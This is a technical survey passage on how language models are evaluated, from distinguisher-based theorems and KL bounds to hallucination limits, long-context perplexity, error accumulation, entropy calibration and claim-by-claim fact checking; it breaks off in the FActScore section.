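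Next-token accuracy has the same weakness for language models, since two models can always rank the same token as most likely and still assign different probabilities. Schrift and Shamir do not discuss next-token loss, but it does depend on those probabilities, which is why the later theorems concern loss. A model that used the first two bits to predict the last would have a loss about 0.010 nats lower on that bit than a model that always gave it a probability of 0.7.

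### Using a distinguisher to lower the loss

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a distinguisher until the distinguisher can no longer tell generated samples from real ones. GANs did very well on images but were never widely adopted for text. In *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue that for text, GANs are a roundabout way of lowering next-token loss, which ordinary training does directly.

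Suppose a distinguisher f has advantage a against a model q, so that it flags the model's text more often than real text. Make a new model by lowering the probability of everything f flags:

$$q'(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}}{Z},$$

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The loss per text then falls by at least a²/2. Take the grader that fails 8% of a model's medical answers and 3% of the physicians'. Its advantage is 0.05, so each failing answer has its probability multiplied by e^(−0.05), or 0.951, before rescaling. The model's failure rate drops only from 8% to 7.64%, and the loss falls by 0.0024 nats per answer, against a guaranteed 0.00125. Repeating the step brings the rate closer to 3%.

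Conversely, if some model q′ has a lower loss than q, comparing the two models' probabilities gives a distinguisher, which flags texts as generated when they are much more probable under q than under q′. For example, if the two probabilities never differ by more than a factor of e¹⁰ and the loss of q′ is lower by 1 nat per text, the distinguisher's advantage is at least 0.05.

All this assumes that the family of models contains the reweighted model. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use human ages to show what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose every available model is a uniform distribution from 0 to some maximum. The model with the lowest loss has a maximum of 119, the age of the oldest person alive when they wrote, because any smaller maximum gives that person zero probability and makes the loss infinite. But about 17% of the ages drawn from this model are 100 or more, which anyone would notice.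 A model with a smaller maximum would look more realistic despite its infinite loss.

Computing Z for whole documents requires summing probabilities over every possible document. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this by working one token at a time, which limits the sum to the vocabulary. Their algorithm takes a distinguisher that can tell the model's next token from the real one, builds it into the model, and repeats until no one can supply a distinguisher with an advantage above ε. Starting from a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, with ε = 0.1, it needs at most about 2,200 rounds. However, it covers only one new token at a time, and someone has to find each distinguisher.

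### Cao and Vempala's theorem

Cao and Vempala extend the result to windows of k tokens and remove the need to find any distinguisher. Their models are recurrent neural networks, like the LSTMs trained on Dickens and Shakespeare, and so are their distinguishers. A network's size is its number of nodes, some of which form its memory. Its running time is the number of times it updates its nodes for each token.

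The evaluator chooses the window length k, the largest acceptable advantage ε, and limits on the distinguishers' size ℓ and running time τ. V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The procedure is as follows.

1. Pick a whole number j at random between 4k ln V/ε² and 44k ln V/ε².
2. Among all networks with at most 17(ℓ+k)j² nodes, of which at most 12(ℓ+k)j are memory, find the one with the lowest next-token loss. A limit on running time also applies, and it rises steeply with j.
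3. Do the same for j+1, which allows a slightly larger network.
4. If the loss fell by less than ε²/4k, keep the smaller network. Otherwise continue to the next size.

No next-k-token distinguisher within the limits ℓ and τ has an advantage above ε against the network that this procedure keeps. With probability at least 0.9, the first two sizes are enough. For a fixed vocabulary, the size of the final network is at most of the order of

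$$\frac{k^2(\ell+k)}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

Halving ε multiplies this bound by 16, and doubling the size of the distinguishers roughly doubles it when they are much larger than the window. The bound does not depend on the document's length, so the same network works for documents of a thousand or a million tokens. Cao and Vempala also prove that the numbers stored in each node need not grow with the document. They present this as answering the worry that errors build up over a long text, though each of their windows starts from a real prefix.

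The main example is a training text made of calculations, such as multi-step arithmetic or logical deductions. If a small network can check a derivation and the training text has no mistakes, the trained network writes incorrect derivations of up to k tokens in at most a fraction ε of cases. That can still be many mistakes. A document of 10,000 tokens contains 100 non-overlapping windows of 100 tokens, so with ε = 0.1 a grader could fail ten more of the model's windows than of the real text's.

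### How the proof works

The proof starts by applying the reweighting step to k tokens at a time. Let d be a next-k-token distinguisher with advantage α against a model q.

1. Cut the document into consecutive blocks of k tokens. Depending on where the first block starts, there are k ways to do this. The advantage is a weighted average over the k ways, so at least one of them has an average gap of α or more. Use that one.
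2. In every block, replace the model's probability for each possible continuation s with

$$q'(s \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{q(s \mid \text{prefix})\,e^{-\alpha d(s)}}{Z}.$$

3. Compare the two models on a real block y. The log probability of y changes by

$$-\alpha d(y) - \ln Z = \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_q[d] - d(y)\big) - \big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_q[d] + \ln Z\big).$$

The first term on the right averages at least α², because the average gap is at least α. The second term is at most α²/2, because ln Z ≤ Z − 1 and e^(−x) + x − 1 ≤ x²/2. The average gain per block is therefore at least α²/2 nats.

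4. A document of n tokens has at least n/2k blocks, so the whole document gains at least α²n/4k nats and each token at least α²/4k.

The result does not depend on document length because the new model corrects every block. If it corrected only one window, the gain per token would shrink as documents got longer, and more corrections would be needed.

To generate text from the new model, a program could sample a block from q and run d on it. If d flagged the block, the program would discard it with probability 1 − e^(−α) and try again. With α = 0.1, it would discard about one flagged block in ten.

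Cao and Vempala have the harder task of building a recurrent network that computes the new model's probability for every next token. That probability depends on d's output on every possible completion of the block, so their network runs through all V^k continuations and adds up the results. It has to return to the same starting point before each one. Keeping a second copy of the whole network for this would double its size with every correction, so they copy only the memory nodes, and the memory grows by a fixed amount per correction. The total size grows with the square of the number of corrections, which gives k²/ε⁴.

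The last part of the proof removes the need to know what the distinguisher looks for. Suppose the best network of one size still had a distinguisher with an advantage above ε. The reweighted network would fit within the next size and have a loss lower by more than ε²/4k, so the best network of the next size would too. If the lowest loss falls by less than that from one size to the next, the best network of the smaller size has no such distinguisher.

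Large drops also cannot happen often. A network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln V per token, and no loss is below zero, so at most 4k ln V/ε² sizes can be followed by a drop of more than ε²/4k. The procedure picks its starting size at random from ten times as many sizes, so it succeeds on the first attempt at least 90% of the time.

For an advantage of 10% on windows of 100 tokens, the drop in loss is 0.1²/400 = 0.000025 nats per token. The slower yearly decline in OpenAI's published losses, 0.022, is almost 900 times as large. So a distinguisher that fails one extra window in ten may correspond to an improvement that hardly shows in the loss.

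### The limit that KL divergence sets

Cao and Vempala's upper bound on advantage, which came to 0.059 in the parity example, follows from a short argument. Write κ for the KL divergence per token, the avoidable part of the loss. At each position, the total variation distance over the next k tokens limits the gap. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence for k tokens is the sum of k single-token terms, so averaging over positions gives

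$$\text{advantage} \leq \sqrt{\frac{k\,\kappa}{2}}.$$

| Avoidable loss per token | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.71 | no limit |
| 0.001 nats | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

A 100-token test may therefore still have an advantage of up to 0.22 against a model whose avoidable loss is 0.001 nats per token. Lowering that limit to 0.01 would require an avoidable loss of 0.000002 nats per token.

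We can check both results on the trigram model and its two six-token sentences about losing one's mind. Given a real prefix, the model picks the wrong pronoun half the time, and a four-token window includes that pronoun at four of every six starting positions, so the advantage is 1/3. The model's excess loss is 0.69 nats per sentence, or 0.116 per token, so the formula allows an advantage of up to 0.48. The reweighting step guarantees a reduction of only 0.007 nats per token out of the possible 0.116.

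The KL bound covers every distinguisher, however large or slow, but nobody can compute it for real text because the entropy of real text is unknown. The main theorem applies only to distinguishers of limited size, but using it requires only the difference between two models' losses.

### How far actual training is from the theorem

The theorem requires the network with the lowest loss of all networks within the limits. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum. If a slightly larger model is only barely better, that may be because training didn't find the improvement.

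Measuring the difference also takes a very large sample. Suppose two models' log probabilities for a token typically differ by 0.1 nats in either direction. Even if tokens were independent, the standard error from 16 million of them would be 0.000025 nats, as large as the drop the evaluator is looking for.

The proof uses very large networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, k = 100, ε = 0.1 and distinguishers of at most 1,000 nodes, the smallest size limit that the procedure might try is about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ nodes, which is more than 8,000 times the 405 billion parameters of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. These sizes are upper bounds used in the proof. Much smaller networks may pass the same tests, but the theorem does not cover them.

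It also assumes that the loss is an average over the training distribution. Real training uses a finite sample, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents are enough. This matters because a network can lower its loss on a sample by memorising it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues measure advantage on the training sample, where a distinguisher that only recognises the training documents can have an advantage close to 1. Building that distinguisher into the model would train it to copy those documents.

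The theorem is about recurrent networks, but leading language models are transformers. Only the middle step of the proof, which constructs a slightly larger network to carry out the reweighting, is specific to recurrent networks. The reweighting itself works for any distribution, and the argument about loss minimisation works for any family of models in which a slightly larger member can carry out the reweighting. Extending the theorem to transformers would require constructing such a transformer, which is difficult because a standard transformer performs a limited amount of computation per token, while the existing construction runs through every possible continuation.

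*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) bounds the error in next-token prediction by transformers trained with a special dynamic-programming method. The bound has separate terms for imperfect training and a limited sample, which Cao and Vempala set aside, and for finite memory and the limits of the architecture. If a bound of this kind limits the avoidable log loss, then by the KL inequality it also limits what k-token tests can detect.

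### Factoring is easy to check and hard to write

The theorem's most serious restriction is its running time, which grows exponentially with k²/ε² for a fixed vocabulary. This is because every correction runs through all the continuations again, and thousands of corrections may be nested. With the figures above (50,000 tokens, k = 100, ε = 0.1), the permitted number of steps per token has more than 200 million digits.

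Cao and Vempala use prime factors to show why some limitation of this sort is probably unavoidable. In their example, the training documents have the form "The prime factors of 8051 are 83 × 97", but with primes hundreds of digits long. A program that can work in any order can easily produce such documents by picking two random primes, multiplying them, and then writing the sentence with the product first. A small program can also easily check a document by multiplying the factors and testing whether they are prime.

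A language model writes from left to right, so once it has written the product, it has to find the factors. Cryptographers assume that no efficient program can do this for products of large random primes. Cao and Vempala show that, under this assumption, the total variation distance between any efficient language model's documents and the real ones is at least 0.99 for long enough numbers. The difficulty comes from the order of writing, since if the documents said "83 × 97 = 8051", the model would mainly have to produce primes and multiply them.

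The theorem still holds here because it guarantees a network of moderate size but sets no useful limit on its running time. In effect, that network tries every possible answer and runs the checker on each. A model that has to answer in a reasonable time can't do this, so it can have the lowest loss that any practical model achieves and still fail a simple check nearly every time.

The loss doesn't reveal this either. The factors of a given number are fully determined, so a perfect model would have zero loss on them. A practical model can do little better than guess the digits of the first factor, so its loss there is about ln 10 = 2.3 nats per digit. Every other practical model has the same loss on those digits, so they look like unpredictable text. When larger models stop improving on some kind of text, the cause may be real randomness or a pattern that takes too much computation to use.

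Much ordinary writing probably isn't like this. Cao and Vempala note that for some kinds of structure, methods such as dynamic programming can add up the continuations without listing them, which may reduce the running time. Nobody has worked out which features of real documents allow this.

### Why low loss does not guarantee true statements

A fact checker with a large database is a much bigger distinguisher than a program that multiplies two numbers. Its facts have to be stored in its nodes or in the numbers those nodes hold, and the size of the model in the theorem grows with both. If the checker needs ten million nodes and k, ε and the vocabulary are the same as before, the smallest network in the procedure is allowed about 3 × 10¹⁹ nodes. For any smaller model, the theorem does not rule out a large advantage for the fact checker.

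Kalai and colleagues show that on some facts it must have one, because a finite training text doesn't contain enough information. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others, and the training text has no mistakes but sometimes says "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that answer a question which gets an answer nowhere else in the training text. Let m be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

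$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples, of which 20% are facts seen only once, a model with δ = 0 makes errors at least 18% of the time. The bound is nearly exact, since Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient, calibrated method whose error rate in this case is at most about 20%.

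Alan Turing used the share of facts seen once to estimate how often new facts will appear. If 20% of the examples in a sample are the only ones of their kind, then about 20% of new questions will be about something the sample never mentioned. A model trained on the sample cannot learn those answers from it. The model could output "I don't know", but the real text in this setting usually contains a date, so a model that imitates it will produce dates about as often.

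The calibration term δ is the difference between how often answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m occur in real text and how often they occur in the model's own output. This is also the advantage of a distinguisher that outputs 1 on those answers. Kalai and colleagues show that a model with a nonzero δ could lower its loss just by rescaling the probabilities of that group, much as in the reweighting step. Training for low loss therefore pushes δ towards zero, and a small δ makes errors on rare facts unavoidable.

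This doesn't contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem, which assumes access to the whole distribution. A model that matched an error-free distribution exactly would make no errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that training it would take a prohibitively large amount of data.

A system can avoid all errors if it doesn't have to match real text. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but anyone could tell its output from real text after a few questions. Some theorists leave the training distribution out of the problem. For example, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies algorithms that see examples of a language and must produce new correct strings, with errors allowed only at a limited rate.

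Real training text also contains mistakes. If 5% of the pages on some medical topic repeat a misconception, a model that matches them perfectly will repeat it 5% of the time. No distinguisher, whatever its size or window length, can detect this error by comparing the model's text with those pages, so the evaluator needs a more accurate standard of comparison.

Kalai and colleagues note that the later training that produces an assistant reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If the assistant repeats the medical misconception only 1% of the time, a fact checker has an advantage of 0.04 in distinguishing its text from the original pages, because the assistant is more accurate on this point.

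The same stage can also make a model less reliable about its own uncertainty. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues blame part of the remaining error on benchmarks that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model trained to score well on them learns to guess.

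## What average prediction error hides, and how errors build up with length

Next-token loss is an average over every position in a text, so a model can fail at the few positions that matter most and still have a low loss. On strings of 1,000 bits, the model that did not use the even-parity rule had a loss only 0.0007 nats per token higher than the best possible. A theorem about models with short memories shows that failures on many other kinds of long-range structure also add little to the average loss.

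The loss also measures only predictions that follow real text. When a model writes a long document, it has to continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes.

### A short memory is enough for a low average error

Mutual information measures how much knowing one part of a text reduces the uncertainty about another part. Suppose half the documents in a collection are in English and half in French, and a reader can learn only the language of a document's second half from its first half. The mutual information between the two halves is then one bit, or 0.69 nats.

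Let I be the mutual information between everything before a point in a text and everything after it, averaged over all points. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove that the best Markov model over the last L tokens satisfies

$$\text{average KL error} \leq \frac{I}{L}.$$

The error here is relative to an ideal predictor that knows the source and remembers the entire past. If I is 10 nats, a memory of 1,000 tokens is enough for an average error of 0.01 nats per token. The formula does not depend on the distance between the related parts of the text.

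This is because each surprising word reveals something about the past, which helps the model predict later words. The proof makes this argument exact. Suppose the first chapter of a novel establishes that the narrator is a surgeon, and by chapter 20 a model with a short memory no longer has access to that fact. It will give the word "scalpel" a low probability. But "scalpel" is evidence that the narrator is a surgeon, so after seeing it the model will predict "suture" better a few lines later.

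1. Cut the text at some point. On average, the tokens before the cut share I nats with all the tokens after it.
2. Reveal the tokens after the cut one at a time. Each one uses up part of the shared information, and the parts cannot add up to more than I.
3. For each of the first L tokens after the cut, a window of L tokens reaches back at least as far as the cut. The short-memory model therefore has everything written since the cut, and its extra error on a token is no larger than that token's part.
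4. The L errors add up to at most I, so they average at most I/L.

A hidden Markov model moves between n hidden states and produces each token according to its current state. The past can affect the future only through that state, so I is at most ln n. For a million states, this is 13.8 nats, and a memory of 1,382 tokens guarantees an average error of at most 0.01 nats, however slowly the states change. Sharan and colleagues also show that for some hidden Markov models, no predictor with a much shorter memory can do as well.

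Their example is a source that repeats one fixed string of n bits forever, so every bit equals the one n places earlier. If the string is a million random bits, a model that sees only the previous 30 bits can predict almost every bit, because most runs of 30 bits occur at only one place in the string. At about 470 of the million positions, the preceding 30 bits also occur elsewhere, followed by a different bit. The model typically gives the right bit a probability of one half at these positions, so its average error is about 0.0003 nats per bit.

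When this model generates text, however, it jumps to another place in the string at about half of those positions and continues from there. This happens roughly once every 4,300 bits, so the model will practically never write out the whole string in order. Yet every 31-bit window of its output also occurs in the real string.

### How much information the halves of a real text share

In language, the shared information I seems to grow with length, which makes the theorem less worrying than it would be if I were a small constant. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) estimated I by having Meta's Llama 3.1 405B predict the second half of a passage with and without the first half. In books from before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles, I grew as a power of the passage's length, over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of the exponent that the paper reviews range from about 0.5 to 0.95.

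If the exponent is 0.5, the two halves of a text share ten times as much information when the text is 100 times as long. The memory must also be ten times as long to guarantee the same average error, so the fraction of the text it covers falls by a factor of ten.

This measure differs from the correlations between pairs of distant characters or words that researchers use to study long-range structure. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen token. Any two tokens in it are perfectly correlated at any distance, which suggests a lot of long-range structure. But the two halves of the text share only the identity of that token, and a model that remembers only the previous token predicts the rest of the text perfectly.

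Chen and colleagues also prove that a model can capture all of the shared information only if its memory grows at least as fast as that information does. Transformers keep a record of every earlier token, so their memory grows with each token. Recurrent networks and the newer Mamba models have fixed-size memory. On 4,096-token passages from books, a Mamba model with 130 million parameters predicted early tokens about as well as a transformer with 125 million, but it did worse on later ones. A single average over all positions would not show that the gap was in the later tokens.

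Cao and Vempala use a recurrent network whose memory stays the same size for documents of any length. Their theorem is compatible with this result because it lets the network lose information, as long as no small test on k tokens gains an advantage above ε.

### Scoring the positions that depend on distant text

Sharan and colleagues conclude that average error is not a good metric for training or evaluating models where long-range structure matters. They mention *Sunspring*, a short film with a script written by an LSTM. Most sentences in the script make sense on their own, but there is no overall plot. They consider average error perfectly suitable for other purposes, such as financial prediction or recognising characters in scanned pages.

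They propose instead to score a model only at chosen positions, so that it cannot do well by predicting the easy ones. They compare this to training a model to answer questions about a text instead of predicting all of it. They also suggest giving more weight to uncommon words than to words like "a" and "the", but suspect a version of their theorem would hold for that metric too.

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured perplexity at chosen positions on LongEval, a benchmark in which a model has to find a number on a particular line of a long text. Most of the words in the answer repeat the question. Perplexity on the tokens of the number closely tracked the models' accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens hardly tracked it.

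Ordinary text does not come with its important tokens marked. Fang and colleagues find them with a reference model, which predicts each token once from the full context and once from only a short stretch before it. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, apply the method to government reports in sequences of 32,000 tokens, with a short stretch of 4,000 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

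- The full context lowers the reference model's loss on it by more than 2 nats, which means that its probability rises at least 7.4-fold.
- The loss with the full context is below 2 nats, which means a probability of at least 0.135. This excludes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full context.

The score, called LongPPL, is the perplexity of the model under evaluation on the set K of key tokens:

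$$\text{LongPPL}(q)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}\log q(x_t\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})\right).$$

On LongEval, where the answers are known, rules of this kind separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy. In a collection of government reports, Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition. Across several models, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks, while ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with them. LongPPL's correlation is negative because lower perplexity is better. The small share of key tokens helps explain why ordinary perplexity tracks the scores so poorly. If 2% of tokens are key tokens and a model doubles the probability it gives each one, its average loss falls by only 0.014 nats.

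Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL to measure the benefit of extra training on long texts. They trained models in 109 configurations and fitted a formula that predicts the logarithm of LongPPL from model size and the amounts of short and long training text. The formula's average error for larger models was below 2%. Their largest model also improved on separate long-context tasks as training on long texts continued.

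Ordinary perplexity is sometimes informative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment that used several methods to extend the context of a single model, LLaMA2-7B. Across the resulting versions, perplexity on long reports correlated with performance on long-context tasks. The versions shared a base model, which probably removed many of the other differences that affect perplexity.

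LongPPL also needs long texts with enough key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports unstable values for texts with fewer than ten key tokens and excludes those texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found LongPPL less useful than ordinary perplexity for comparing ways of writing out short chains of reasoning, with rank correlations of about 0.6 against 0.82. Because LongPPL uses a reference model to select the key tokens, it leaves out any long-range connection that model misses.

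The loss is still biased at better-chosen positions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues that perplexity tends to favour less confident models, especially on long contexts. Suppose a token must be one of two names. Model A always gives one name a probability of 0.999, and that name is right 95% of the time. Model B always gives one name a probability of 0.9, and that name is right 90% of the time. Model A is more accurate but has a higher average loss, 0.35 nats compared with 0.33 for model B. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model gives the right name the higher probability should therefore also report accuracy at the chosen positions.

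### From failures per window to failures per document

If each window of a document fails independently with probability 1%, a document of 100 windows contains at least one failure with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}=0.63.$$

To keep 95% of such documents free of failures, the rate per window would have to be about 0.05%.

The share of documents with no bad windows depends heavily on whether windows in the same document fail independently. Suppose each document has 100 windows and 1% of all windows fail. If 1% of documents fail in every window, the other 99% are clean. If every document has exactly one bad window, none are clean. An evaluator who samples single windows from many documents would see a 1% failure rate in both cases and could not tell them apart. Grading all the windows of the same document would distinguish them.

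*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) applies the same calculation to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability r and one mistake ruins the task, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(r) steps. That is about 69 steps for r = 0.99 and 693 for r = 0.999. A model that gains less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore become able to complete tasks ten times as long.

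Their experiment shows that r can fall as a task goes on. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Qwen3 32B, the best of seven models, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of its runs would have been free of mistakes after 15 turns.

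### Continuing from mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it each contributed to the decline. They replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

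Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, including in the largest models. This may be because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

Cao and Vempala's distinguishers test a model only under the first of these conditions, because each window follows a real prefix. In this experiment, the large models would have scored almost perfectly on such a test at turn 100, but in use their accuracy also depends on how many mistakes they have already made.

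Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers. A model writing page 40 of a report cannot ignore its earlier text as freely, because page 40 has to agree with the pages before it.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a counter that only goes up by one, and the models kept the count correctly over runs in which the running total fails.

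### Whether Cao and Vempala's theorem rules out accumulation

Errors accumulate when a model continues its own text. Cao and Vempala write that their result "addresses the issue of accumulated error", but their guarantee covers only windows that follow real text.

Suppose a model goes off course in 1% of windows and then writes nonsense until the end of the document. A test that gives the model a real prefix before each window finds 1% of windows bad, because the model always starts on course. When the model writes all 100 windows of a document itself, on average 37% of them are bad, and the last one is bad 63% of the time. A second model that goes off course equally often but recovers in the next window gets the same test result, but only about 1% of the windows in its own documents are bad. Training does little to favour the second model, because real text rarely contains the kind of prefix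 that a model would have to recover from.

The theorem can't be extended to whole documents by replacing real windows with the model's one at a time, as in Yao's proof, and adding up the effects. To measure how replacing the third window changes the result of a test on the whole document, a distinguisher would have to run the model from there to the end. It would need to contain the model, and the theorem covers only distinguishers much smaller than the model. Even if it covered larger ones, the limits for 100 windows with ε = 0.01 would add up to 1, which rules out nothing.

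The KL inequality covers tests of any size. Setting k equal to the document length n gives a limit of √(nκ/2) for whole documents, where κ is the avoidable loss per token. This limit grows with length, and if κ is 0.001 nats, it reaches 1 at 2,000 tokens. The theorem therefore shows that a model's rate of new mistakes after real text need not rise with document length, but it does not show what the model does after making a mistake.

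### Entropy calibration

Evaluators can test for accumulated error by measuring how uncertain a model becomes as it continues its own text. A model is entropy calibrated if its average negative log probability is the same on its own text as on real text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[-\log q(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log q(x)\right].$$

The left side is the model's entropy, and the right side is its loss on a whole document. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can easily estimate both and compare them position by position. If they start equal and the entropy then rises above the loss, the model is becoming more uncertain in its own text than in real text.

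*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test and found a large upward drift in the models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, equivalent to choosing among about 24 equally likely tokens, but the same measure rose to 61.2 on its own long texts. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, even a model with very low avoidable loss can drift this way, and that the possible drift grows with length.

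A drift in entropy can be corrected like an advantage on a test, by reweighting whole texts according to how improbable they are under the model. Braverman and colleagues prove that this removes the drift and lowers the loss, but the guaranteed reduction in loss is only about 0.004 nats per token for a drift of GPT-2's size (0.95 nats per token) and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Passing the test does not show that a text is coherent. A trigram model with the correct counts writes phrases like "she was losing his mind", yet it is perfectly calibrated. Its uncertainty depends only on the last two tokens, and pairs of tokens have the right frequencies in its own text.

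### Larger models drift almost as much

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on 19 models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. (Steven Cao is a different person from the Cao of Cao and Vempala.) The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. Each continuation started from 128 tokens of real text and ran to at most 1,024 tokens. The test used 5,000 examples for each dataset.

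The entropy of the models' own text kept rising from position to position, while their loss on real text stayed level or fell slightly. The calibration error, which is the average amount by which the entropy exceeded the loss, shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. A model ten times as large therefore has about 11% less calibration error on text and about 50% less on code.

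Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens are the cause. Some tokens occur only once in a model's training text, which therefore gives little evidence of what should follow them. In their simplified version, a model that has written such a token switches permanently to a higher-entropy distribution. The chance of this switch at each step is the share of the training text made up of tokens that occur once. The same kind of share sets the minimum error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays.

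This share falls slowly when the data have many rare items. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the share after m training tokens falls roughly as m^(1/α−1). With α = 1.5, ten times as much data cuts it by more than half. With α = 1.1, it falls by only about a fifth. Cao and colleagues measured α for each dataset and compared the predicted exponents with those they found:

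| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The prediction that code improves faster is correct, but three datasets are not much evidence, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also strictly requires α to be above 1, which it isn't for Wikipedia. The newer families improved somewhat faster with size than the older ones, perhaps because their developers used cleaner, less varied text at the end of training. This is hard to check because companies publish little about their training data.

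### When entropy is too low

Users rarely see this drift because developers suppress it. Lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens reduces entropy, but it also raises the loss on real text, which contains many unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the largest tuned models, the entropy was below the loss. The effect varied between model families. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the entropy error, possibly because of a problem with the software settings.

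The two errors look quite different in the text. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from an untuned model, Qwen2.5-14B, by entropy. The high-entropy excerpts were incoherent, including one that describes kiwi "tossed with autoimmune syrups". The low-entropy excerpts, such as a very long numbered list of tropical storms, were repetitive or copied from the training text.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a program could remove the drift without raising the loss if it could predict, for each possible next token, the entropy of the text that would follow. It would lower the probability of tokens that lead to very uncertain continuations. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so it is far too slow to use.

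Some evidence suggests that deployed models produce low-entropy text. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the entropy per word of long texts from two services, Mistral and Blablador, and found it lower than in a corpus of American English. Such estimates depend heavily on sample size, and the comparison does not separate the effects of tuning from those of subject matter and style.

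## Checking facts one claim at a time

A biography with natural word frequencies, low loss and steady entropy can still give the wrong year of birth. To find that error, an evaluator has to compare the text with an outside reference. Long texts usually mix true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole text isn't very informative. The standard method is therefore to split the text into short claims, look up each one and report the share that the reference supports.

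*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave this method its usual form, with Wikipedia as the reference. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2024) extended it with SAFE, which rewrites vague claims before checking them with Google searches.

### The five steps on a short biography

Suppose a model writes this paragraph:

> Mary I became Queen of England in 1553. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and his second wife, Catherine of Aragon. Her half-brother Edward had succeeded their father in 1547.

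1. **Split the text.** A language model breaks the paragraph into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each. One possible list has eight: Mary became Queen of England; this happened in 1553; she was Henry's daughter; she was Catherine's daughter; Catherine was his second wife; Edward was Mary's half-brother; he succeeded their father; he did so in 1547.
2. **Make each claim self-contained.** "He succeeded their father" becomes "Edward VI succeeded Henry VIII as King of England".
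3. **Retrieve evidence.** A program searches for passages relevant to the claim.
4. **Label the claim.** A language model reads the claim and the passages and decides whether they support it. Catherine was Henry's first wife, so the fifth claim fails.
5. **Average the labels.** Seven of the eight claims pass, so the score is 87.5%.

For a text y with a list of claims A_y and a reference C, the FActScore is

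$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf 1[\,C \text{ supports } a\,].$$

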